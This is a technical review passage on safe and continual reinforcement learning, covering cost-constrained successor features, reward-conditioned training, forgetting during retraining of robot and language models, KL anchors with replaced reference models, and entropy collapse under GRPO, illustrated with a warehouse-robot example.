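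The bound applies to a combined score of reward and safety penalties, so it doesn't show that the agent meets its limit. A high reward can make up for too many hazard entries. Choosing the highest-scoring action also works poorly when the best way to meet a limit is to mix policies. At a limit of 2.5, the best use of A and B is to follow each on half of the shifts, which gives 8.5 deliveries and exactly 2.5 hazard entries on average. With a penalty of 1 per hazard entry, A and B are tied, and the scoring rule doesn't make the robot divide its shifts evenly between them. Feng and colleagues leave randomised policies with a similar guarantee as an open problem.

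### How SFT-CoP performed

The researchers tested SFT-CoP on three kinds of simulated task:

- In the four-room world, an agent collected objects and avoided traps in 128 tasks, with 20,000 steps of training on each.
- A two-jointed arm trained on four targets in a workspace with six unsafe regions, and the researchers tested it on eight other targets.
- A robot drove to a goal in a room with two buttons, one of them inside a trap. The rewards for pressing the buttons changed over four tasks.

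SFT-CoP generally had the fewest safety failures of the methods tested, and its rewards rose as it trained on more tasks. Two constrained algorithms that learned each task without transfer did much worse. One of them, CPO, needed about 350,000 steps to learn a safe policy for the arm but had only 100,000 per task.

Another baseline, a version of successor features that penalises variable returns, avoided objects that gave a positive reward only 5% of the time, as if they were dangerous. SFT-CoP didn't have this problem, because it treats cost separately from reward.

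In the four-room world, agents that estimated how much weight to give cost had fewer failures than agents that ignored cost or gave it a fixed weight of 1. Updating the estimate less often led to more failures, though still fewer than with a fixed weight of 0 or 1. In another test, the agent copied the successor features from the previous task and estimated the weight as usual, but did not choose among several stored policies. It failed about as often, but collected less reward and didn't improve on later tasks. Much of the safety therefore seems to come from estimating the weight, and much of the reward from choosing among stored policies.

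The agents still entered traps while learning because they sometimes took random actions. When the researchers turned off this exploration after 64 tasks in the four-room world, failures almost stopped. This suggests that the learned policies mostly avoid traps, but without exploration the agent loses its main way of finding a better route.

In all three settings, the rewards changed from task to task while the hazards stayed the same. The experiments therefore show that an agent can stay fairly safe when its task changes, which CPO failed to do in the tests by Coursey and colleagues. None of the three settings tested how well an agent copes when the hazards change.

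Another way to handle a changed limit is to check it directly, without using a penalty. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains several policies on recorded data. In each state, its algorithm compares the policies' actions, discards those that would break the current limit and takes the remaining one with the highest expected future reward. At the start of a shift with a limit of 2.5, this rule would reject A and follow B. The rule is simple, but it too can choose only among the stored policies' actions.

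### Moving the hazards after training

Girstl and colleagues changed where the costs were. Their algorithm, SafeDSR, uses one network to predict the successor features of its current policy, with separate weights for reward and cost. It applies the penalty for cost only when choosing an action, whereas their baseline, SafeDQN, includes the penalty in what its critic learns.

Before changing the costs, the researchers compared SafeDSR with 12 other methods on maps of one, two or three rooms. The agent had to reach a goal while taking at most five steps on costly ground. The table shows how many times each method reached the goal within this limit during 500,000 steps of training, averaged over the middle half of ten runs.

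| Method | One room | Two rooms | Three rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDSR | 3,792 | 2,138 | 682 |
| SafeDQN | 8,164 | 98 | 0 |
| Best of the other 11 | 6,899 | 9 | 0 |

SafeDSR did worse than SafeDQN on the easiest map but far better on the larger ones. The two use the same exploration strategy, so separating features from their weights probably helped. With longer training, though, SafeDQN could reach a much higher success rate in two rooms. The comparison with the other 11 methods is weaker because the researchers tuned SafeDSR but left those methods at their default settings. SafeDSR and SafeDQN also explored heavily, taking a random action a quarter of the time even late in training.

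The researchers then changed the shape of the costly area on the two-room map. Besides inverting the original diamond, they replaced it with a large square that left only narrow safe strips at the top and bottom. They let the agent adapt in three stages:

1. Update only the reward and cost weights, keeping the old price and successor features.
2. Adjust the price for 100,000 steps.
3. Retrain the whole system for another 100,000 steps.

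With the square, the first stage was enough for the agent to avoid most of the newly costly ground. With the inverted diamond, updating the cost weights also generally helped, but the later stages had mixed effects.

The inverted diamond is harder because SafeDSR stores the successor features of only one policy. It therefore scores each first step as if the agent would then return to its old behaviour. If the old route lies almost entirely on ground that is now costly, every first step scores badly. Girstl and colleagues say that retraining the successor features is generally necessary when the policy has to change too much.

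The inverted diamond also opened up ground that the old constraint may have kept the agent from exploring. The agent can lack both useful features for that ground and experience of where its actions lead there. Some agents' feature networks had trained beforehand on random observations of the map, which supplied only the features because they contained no information about movement. Full retraining could then supply the experience, which may be why it tended to help those agents.

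The researchers compare these observations to random pictures of an empty warehouse. Such pictures would be easy to collect in many workplaces, but a robot would still have to drive to the end of an aisle to find out whether it can turn round there.

### Training for many rewards in advance

Instead of storing several policies, engineers can train one policy that takes the reward weights as an input. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, did this without having the agent practise each reward separately. Their method, RCRL, works as follows:

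1. The agent always acts under its usual, or nominal, reward.
2. The replay buffer stores the parts of the reward separately, such as speed achieved and energy used.
3. For each step in a training batch, the algorithm either keeps the nominal weighting or draws a different one, with equal probability by default.
4. It recomputes the reward with this weighting, and trains the actor and critic with the weighting as an extra input.

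In one version, the algorithm multiplies each part's weight by a random factor between 0.25 and 4. If the usual penalty were 1 per hazard entry, the warehouse robot would train on penalties from 0.25 to 4. The engineers could then set the penalty to 2 without retraining the robot.

RCRL was designed mainly to improve learning of the nominal task, and it did so by about 10% on 23 simulated control tasks. On a set of four tasks with a simulated dog, a multi-task version learned 2.3 times as fast as the same algorithm without RCRL. Performance fell significantly when the network lacked an input identifying which reward applied. A small network gained nothing from the extra rewards.

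The researchers also tested whether the policy could adapt to new goals by changing the reward input after training, with no further updates. The new goals were different running speeds in one task, different standing heights in another and different penalties on large actions in a third. The average score on these goals was 0.26 with ordinary training and 0.58 with RCRL. An agent trained directly on these goals did somewhat better but used three times as many steps.

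RCRL did worse the further the new goal was from the nominal one, because it learns about other rewards only from what the nominal policy does. If the usual penalty keeps the warehouse robot out of the hazard zone, the buffer contains almost no trips through it, and recomputing the rewards with a lower penalty can't show what such trips would achieve. Nauman and colleagues acknowledge that goals requiring rarely visited states or actions may need more exploration.

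They also varied the reward that guided exploration. On 18 tasks, this agent did worse on the nominal task than one that explored only under the nominal reward, though still slightly better than ordinary training. In a separate comparison on ten tasks, an agent that acted under many different preferences scored slightly better on the alternative rewards but worse on the nominal one. Preparing for future changes can therefore reduce performance on the nominal task, and engineers have to guess which changes are likely enough to justify that.

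In that comparison, RCRL performed much better than a successor-feature method with a budget of 500,000 steps. This doesn't settle which approach is better for retraining, because successor features may need broader experience before they become useful. The researchers also didn't test RCRL with a separate cost limit.

Training agents on a new task's reward before retraining them on that task had mixed effects. Compared with ordinary training, RCRL changed performance during retraining by −12% to +25%, depending on the pair of tasks. Differences in the surroundings, such as obstacles that appeared only in the second task, may explain some of this variation.

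### Exploration that re-scoring can't replace

With re-scoring, an agent doesn't have to relearn the results of behaviour it already knows. It still has to explore to find behaviour that none of its stored policies produces, and sometimes to learn what the new reward is.

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers methods that extend successor features to large collections of policies. These methods train without a task reward, then select a policy for whatever reward engineers specify. Engineers usually provide example states with their rewards, and the algorithm fits the reward weights to them. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the standard fit can be inaccurate for high rewards, which can lead the algorithm to select a suboptimal policy. For example, if only 10 of 1,000 recorded states earn a reward,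 a fit that predicts near-zero reward for every state can have a small average error and still miss all 10.

Sometimes there are no examples to fit. If the reward comes from a customer's reactions, the agent has to act before it can learn what the customer wants. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, use the stored behaviours themselves to explore. At each step, their algorithm chooses the behaviour z with the highest value of

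ψ(s, z) · ŵ + √β ‖ψ(s, z)‖_V⁻¹

where ŵ is the current estimate of the reward weights. The second term is a bonus for behaviours that lead to features the agent has seen little of, and β sets its size. In the simplest case, each feature marks one area of the map and V counts the visits to each area. The bonus for spending a given amount of time in an area visited 100 times is then a tenth of the bonus for an area visited once.

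Exploring this way should be more efficient than acting at random, because the agent can already reach the areas it needs to check. But Bagot and colleagues have tested it only on a simple 9-by-9 grid. The method has no cost limit, so it could send a robot into a hazard zone just to measure the penalty. It also explores only with behaviours the model can produce, so it could not reliably find the warehouse detour if the model had never learned it.

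A system can enforce an outright ban without any learning. In *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth propose keeping rules in a database that engineers can edit, and blocking forbidden actions before the agent takes them. The policy then chooses among the remaining actions in proportion to their old probabilities. If it used to take the aisle 98% of the time and two other routes 1% each, it will choose evenly between those two once the aisle is banned, even if one is much better than the other.

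Khandelwal and colleagues accept that an agent may perform poorly in underexplored regions after such an edit, and suggest allowing limited fine-tuning. Their proposal has no experimental results, so it is unclear how much fine-tuning would be enough. Lifting a ban is harder still, because unblocking the aisle gives the robot no experience of using it.

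## Large pretrained models that keep old skills through retraining

When stored policies can't produce the behaviour that new conditions require, engineers have to retrain the network itself. In most experiments so far, retraining put old skills at risk unless engineers added protection, such as stored data or an anchor. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple Recipe Works* that a large robot model could learn one task after another with almost no forgetting, without such protection.

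The retrained models were vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. The main one, OpenVLA-OFT, has seven billion weights and had already learned from large collections of images, text and robot recordings.

### Low-rank updates and group-relative rewards

Training all seven billion weights is expensive, so the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction to it:

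W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million weights, while B and A at rank 32 together contain about 262,000. The correction can still change every entry of W, but only by combining 32 independent patterns. After training, engineers can add BA to W₀, which leaves the network no larger than before.

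For the training itself, the researchers used GRPO, the algorithm that removed most of a language model's entropy in the experiments by Petrenko and colleagues. GRPO is on-policy, meaning that it learns from the current policy's own recent attempts. It has no critic. Instead, the robot attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

A = (R − μ) / σ

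Here R is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group of eight attempts. The robot earned 1 for success and 0 for failure. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58, and training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

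### Five tasks in a row

Hu and colleagues used three sets of simulated tasks. In the spatial set, the arm picks up a black bowl from different places and puts it on a plate. In the object set, it puts different groceries in a basket. The long set combines several steps, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. In each set, the model trained on five tasks one after another, with no access to the earlier ones. The researchers kept five more tasks to test how well it handled tasks it hadn't practiced.

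They compared plain sequential retraining with seven alternatives:

- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds its usual penalty on weight changes.
- Expert replay mixes in stored demonstrations of earlier tasks.
- Dark experience replay stores earlier attempts and trains the model to reproduce its old outputs on them.
- Separate adapters give each task its own LoRA correction.
- SLCA trains the pretrained layers more slowly than the layers that output actions.
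- RETAIN adds only half of each task's weight change to the model.
- Joint training practises all five tasks at once, which isn't possible when tasks arrive over time, so it serves as a reference point.

The table gives success rates in per cent after the last task. Forgetting is the average drop on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

| Method | Spatial | Spatial: forgetting | Spatial: unseen tasks | Object | Long |
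|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential retraining | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 | 93.2 | 89.8 |
| EWC | 66.1 | 0.7 | 52.6 | 82.6 | 86.6 |
| Expert replay | 80.2 | 0.6 | 49.2 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| Dark experience replay | 73.4 | 4.7 | 55.2 | 89.1 | 87.6 |
| Separate adapters | 79.6 | 0.0 | 51.5 | 92.4 | 88.4 |
| SLCA | 69.9 | −0.6 | 56.1 | 84.1 | 86.9 |
| RETAIN | 66.0 | 2.9 | 53.7 | 76.6 | 86.2 |
| Joint training | 85.8 | – | 51.2 | 95.7 | 90.5 |

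Before retraining, the model succeeded 56.9% of the time on the five spatial tasks and 51.5% on the unseen ones. Plain retraining improved both figures, and only joint training finished with higher success on the practised tasks. EWC also prevented forgetting, but there was little to prevent, and its penalty limited how much the model could learn. Doubling the practice on the weakest task closed the gap to joint training in the three settings where it was largest.

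Forgetting also stayed below 2 points when the researchers changed the order of the tasks, moved the cameras or the robot between tasks, or used two other models in different simulators. Forgetting was similar over a sequence of 30 tasks.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

To find out why the model forgot so little, Hu and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with imitation of demonstrations, the large model with a 12-million-weight network, and LoRA with training all the weights. The middle column below is derived from their figures for final success and forgetting.

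| Version (spatial set) | Success before retraining | Success just after each task | Success at the end | Unseen tasks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57% | 81% | 81% | 57% |
| Imitation | 57% | 93% | 30% | 1% |
| Small network | 67% | 22% | 13% | 0% |
| No LoRA | 57% | 40% | 7% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that preventing forgetting requires all three ingredients. The evidence is clearest for on-policy training, because the model trained by imitation learned each task very well and then forgot it. The other two versions performed worse just after practising a task than before any retraining, so the training was damaging more than their memory of earlier tasks.

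The learning rate may explain why the version without LoRA forgot so much. The researchers kept the rate they had used with LoRA, which may have been too high for training every weight. They also tried LoRA at rank 512, which changed the weights in about as many independent patterns as full training did (303 per layer on average, against 325). It still lost only 0.6 points to forgetting, compared with 40.9 for full training, so low rank can't be the whole explanation. The rank-512 version's weight changes were also more even across layers and about a tenth as large, measured by the total strength of all the patterns. Hu and colleagues emphasise the evenness. Full training at a lower learning rate would have shown whether smaller changes are enough to prevent forgetting.

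To explain the effect of model size, they measured how far training on a new task disturbs the weights that mattered in pretraining:

E = Σ fᵢgᵢ² / Σ gᵢ²

Here gᵢ is the new task's gradient for weight i, and fᵢ is that weight's importance to the old tasks, scaled so that the most important weight has a value of 1. For two weights with importances of 1 and 0 and gradients of 1 and 3, E is 0.1. E averaged 0.02 in the large model and 0.16 in the small one. A network with billions of weights seems to have many ways to learn something new without much changing the weights its old skills depend on. But the small network also had a different design and far less pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

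The researchers argue that LoRA doesn't limit what the model can learn here, because a success-or-failure reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt. The five spatial tasks involved about 51,000 attempts, and the LoRA correction had around 100 million weights to store what the model learned from them.

### Old and new behaviour under the same instruction

Every task in these experiments came with its own instruction, such as "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", so the model could learn a new response to a new instruction and leave its old responses alone. A new constraint instead changes the correct response to an existing instruction. The warehouse robot is still told to take a crate to the shelf, but now it must not use the aisle. The engineers want to remove the habit of using the aisle while keeping related skills such as steering and docking. Hu and colleagues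 didn't test this, and none of their tasks had a cost limit.

The experiments also used tasks at which the model already sometimes succeeded, which largely avoids the exploration problem. Suppose the warehouse robot takes the aisle 99% of the time, and after a ban only the outside route earns a reward. Only 8% of groups of eight attempts would include a rewarded one. In the other 92%, every attempt would score zero and the robot would learn nothing. An entropy reward might have helped in such a case, but the experiments didn't use one.

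### Robot models trained by imitation

Engineers often train robot models by imitation because it doesn't require the robot to practise. Two other teams tested how much such models forget, and their papers' titles suggest opposite answers. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used simulated tasks from the benchmark that Hu and colleagues used. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used real robot arms that stacked bowls, pressed buttons and folded clothes.

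The papers' results differ much less than their titles suggest. The table shows forgetting in points out of 100, although the teams calculated it slightly differently. A negative number means that performance on old tasks improved.

| Imitation experiment | Without old data | With replay of old data |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, spatial set | 79 | – |
| Liu and colleagues, object set, Pi0 model | 70 | −1 |
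| Liu and colleagues, object set, GR00T model | 75 | 0 |
| Zhu and colleagues, one real arm | 81 | −2 |
| Zhu and colleagues, two real arms | 69 | −2 |

All three teams found severe forgetting when the model imitated only new demonstrations. The resistance to forgetting that Liu and colleagues report depends on replay, though large models need less of it. With 2% of each task's data stored for replay, two pretrained models lost 10 to 20 points, while small models without pretraining lost 40 to 50. EWC didn't help much, and the GR00T model still lost 77 points with it on the object set.

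Liu and colleagues also found that a lost skill may be easy to recover. They let the Pi0 model forget a task, then trained it on that task again. It regained its best performance in 6% to 11% of the original training time. On three of the four sets of tasks, a small model took longer to relearn a task than it had to learn it the first time. So even when Pi0 failed at an old task, it had kept some of what it had learned. Quick recovery makes retraining less risky for engineers who have kept the old demonstrations, but it doesn't help a robot that needs the skill immediately.

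Zhu and colleagues argue that simulations make forgetting look milder than it is, because the simulated tasks are similar to one another and models may have seen them during pretraining. They also point out that both earlier teams scaled the robot's movements using data from the whole task sequence, including tasks the model hadn't reached yet.

Scaling matters because these models output numbers that software converts into movements. If an output of 0.5 means 5 degrees during one task and 15 degrees after engineers recalculate the scale for the next, the old skill fails even if the network hasn't changed. In *FAN*, Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set a fixed scale from eight general-purpose recordings made before the first task. In tests on real robot arms, this worked better than four methods that based the scale on the tasks themselves.

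The real-robot results come from imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, so they don't contradict Hu and colleagues' main finding. But they show that the low forgetting needs testing outside simulation, on tasks that differ more.

### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Engineers adapt language models either by supervised training on given answers or by reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods on a three-billion-parameter language model that learned mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and on a robot model that learned to pick up a can. The study covered dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. When both methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning kept the model's other abilities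 nearly intact, but supervised training did not.

Their explanation is that many policies can solve a new task, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the old policy. Suppose the warehouse robot takes the aisle on 60% of trips, the packing hall on 30% and the outside route on 10%, and the engineers ban the aisle. If training removes the aisle and scales up the other two in proportion, the robot takes the packing hall on 75% of trips and the outside route on 25%. The KL divergence of this policy from the old one is 1.3 bits, the lowest possible for a policy that never uses the aisle. If the robot instead imitates a person who always takes the outside route, the divergence is 3.3 bits, although both policies obey the ban.

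Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions and with rewards of only 0 or 1, policy-gradient training reaches the successful policy closest to the starting policy. Real training may not preserve a 75/25 split between two good actions, because ordinary gradient steps favour the likelier one.

On-policy training differs from supervised training in that it uses the model's own answers and usually also penalises wrong ones. To separate these effects, the researchers tested an on-policy method that learned only from correct answers, and an offline method that also used wrong answers from another model. The on-policy method forgot as little as GRPO, while the offline one forgot about as much as supervised training. The source of the answers therefore seems to affect forgetting more than the penalties do.

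They also built a toy task in which a network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so 2 is a correct answer to a picture of a 4. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing that the network had learned earlier. When they calculated the set of correct answers closest to the network's existing behavior and used it for supervised training, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore protects old skills only through its tendency to stay close to the old policy.

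The divergence of the old policy from the new one, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy task and 71% in language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for at most 58% in the toy task. Engineers can monitor this divergence without any old data, but Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why it predicts forgetting. They also didn't test the largest models, or algorithms such as SAC that learn from a replay buffer.

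Banning a common action makes the new policy diverge sharply from the old one, however the agent learns. By this measure, any policy that cuts use of the aisle from 60% to 1% of trips diverges from the old one by at least 3 bits. It is unknown whether this would cause as much forgetting as the same divergence did in these experiments.

### A sequence of tasks on which reinforcement learning forgets

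In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that read images and text on medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts in turn, rather than on a single task. All five datasets were recent, so the models were less likely to have seen them already. The table gives average accuracy for a model with four billion weights.

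| Method | Just after training on each task | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL anchor | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO (a variant of GRPO) | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| Their own method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than supervised training, but the forgetting was still considerable. These five tasks differ from one another much more than those used by Hu and colleagues, which all involved putting a bowl on a plate, from five starting points. That similarity may explain why Hu and colleagues saw so little forgetting.

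For language models, the KL anchor usually ties the model to a reference model, normally a copy from before the training. The anchor improved this model's final accuracy, but it did not help consistently across the three model sizes tested, and it reduced how much each model learned. Luo and colleagues attribute the problem to the anchor measuring divergence on the current task's questions, while forgetting depends on how the model's answers to old questions change. Kickstarting had the same weakness on the robot arm with four jobs, where it anchored the policy in the wrong states.

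They prove that the loss of average reward on an old task is at most

B √(HK/2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens (words or parts of words), and K is the average divergence per token on the old task, using natural logarithms. With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of up to 500 tokens and a divergence of only 0.0001 per token, the bound allows a loss of 0.16. A tiny change per token can add up over a long answer.

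Measuring K requires old questions, so their method protects weights instead. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and penalises later changes to them in proportion to the size of the change. Marking random weights instead barely helped, with a final accuracy of 56.2%. Penalising the square of the change, as EWC does, gave only 57.4%. A squared penalty almost vanishes for small changes, so many protected weights can each drift a little.

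*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Lou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports another limit to this protection against forgetting. Answers that earned the same reward differed greatly in how far they diverged from the previous policy, and this divergence was strongly correlated with forgetting. Rewards alone do not lead GRPO to favor answers closer to the previous policy.

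### Replacing the reference model

With a KL anchor, training maximises

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the anchor. For a single choice, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to π_ref e^(r/β).

Suppose the aisle has become safe and now earns 3 points more than the outside route, but the reference policy takes it only 1% of the time. With β = 1, the best anchored policy takes the aisle on 17% of trips. More training won't raise this, because taking the aisle more often would add more anchor penalty than reward. If the engineers make the 17% policy the new reference, the best policy takes the aisle on 80% of trips. A second replacement raises this to 99%.

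ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, uses this idea for language models. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, standard training stalls after a few hundred steps because the model's accumulated divergence from a fixed reference model comes to dominate training. ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model and clears the optimiser's running averages. The model keeps its weights, unlike the networks that Ahn and colleagues reset.

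NVIDIA describes the same technique in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). It trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, for about 16,000 GPU-hours in eight stages. When the first stage was extended, scores on a programming benchmark dropped sharply. When NVIDIA instead replaced the reference and cleared the optimiser, keeping the same settings, the model continued to improve. This is good evidence for doing both together, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. Several later stages also added new data, different rewards or more attempts per question, so the final gains can't all be due to the new references.

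Engineers could also weaken the anchor over time. In theory, lowering β to a half and then a third of its original value leads to the same policies as replacing the reference twice, if each stage runs until it stops improving. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two methods using a reward model trained on human preferences. Weakening the anchor worked better than leaving it fixed but not as well as replacing the reference. The paper explains that a new reference, unlike a weaker anchor to the original, keeps the policy near behaviour that has already proved good.

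If the model has already lost an old skill when engineers copy it to make a new reference, the anchor then holds the model to a policy without that skill.

### Entropy collapse and the range of answers

An anchor can also slow the loss of randomness that researchers call entropy collapse. GRPO needs varied answers because it learns only from differences within a group of them. In NVIDIA's tests without an anchor or any other remedy, entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. Sampling at a higher temperature delayed the decline but didn't stop it. A small KL penalty and an entropy reward that switched on when needed both helped, but the researchers found the entropy reward harder to tune.

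Another remedy raises a limit built into GRPO. The algorithm stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion in one round, often 20%. At that limit, a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2% in a round and needs at least 22 rounds to reach 50%, while one at 90% has almost no effective limit. With a limit of 40%, which gave the best results in NVIDIA's tests, the rare token needs at least 12 rounds. Penalising bad answers less also raised entropy, or randomness, but the model learned less well.

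In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on 120 competition problems. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 10.0% to 19.3%, but its answers became more alike. Sixteen answers from the original model had 15.6 different openings on average, compared with 3.2 for the trained model.

They then let the original model write the answers and substituted the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Given 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. This shows that most of the improvement didn't require the loss of variety that came with it. Running both models at every step takes more computation, so the method is useful for diagnosis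 but isn't a practical remedy.

### Whether long training adds new skills

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model anything new or only makes it choose better among answers it could already produce. They often test this by giving the model many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts, so training that raises its success rate to 90% makes it more reliable without extending what it can solve.

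*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which standard training improved models' first attempts but often failed to increase, and sometimes reduced, the range of problems they could solve with many attempts. The paper attributes this to a lack of reward on the hardest problems. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of including a success. The paper argues that a curriculum can overcome this limitation.

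By contrast, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes ProRL's argument that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems that the original couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. The two positions may be compatible, because a longer run with varied tasks and new references can find rare strategies that a short run leaves unexplored.

NVIDIA's largest gain, 54.8% on logic puzzles, is weaker evidence for new skills than it looks, because part of it came from learning the answer format. The original model often put its answers in the wrong format and so failed even simple arithmetic puzzles. The trained model often made no meaningful progress on several of the harder kinds of puzzle, which the researchers attributed to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge.

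Zhang and colleagues' results also count against the simplest version of the sceptical view, in which training only makes a model favour its likeliest answers. In their tests, a sampling method that does this directly gave no consistent improvement on the competition problems. Forcing every answer to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised the original model's success rate from 10.0% to 13.2%. Keeping that opening and using the original model's own first choice at the later points of disagreement raised the rate only to 14.7%, while using the trained model's choices raised it to 18.4%. The original model could evidently do much of the reasoning, but it needed the trained model's choices at a few points to do it reliably.
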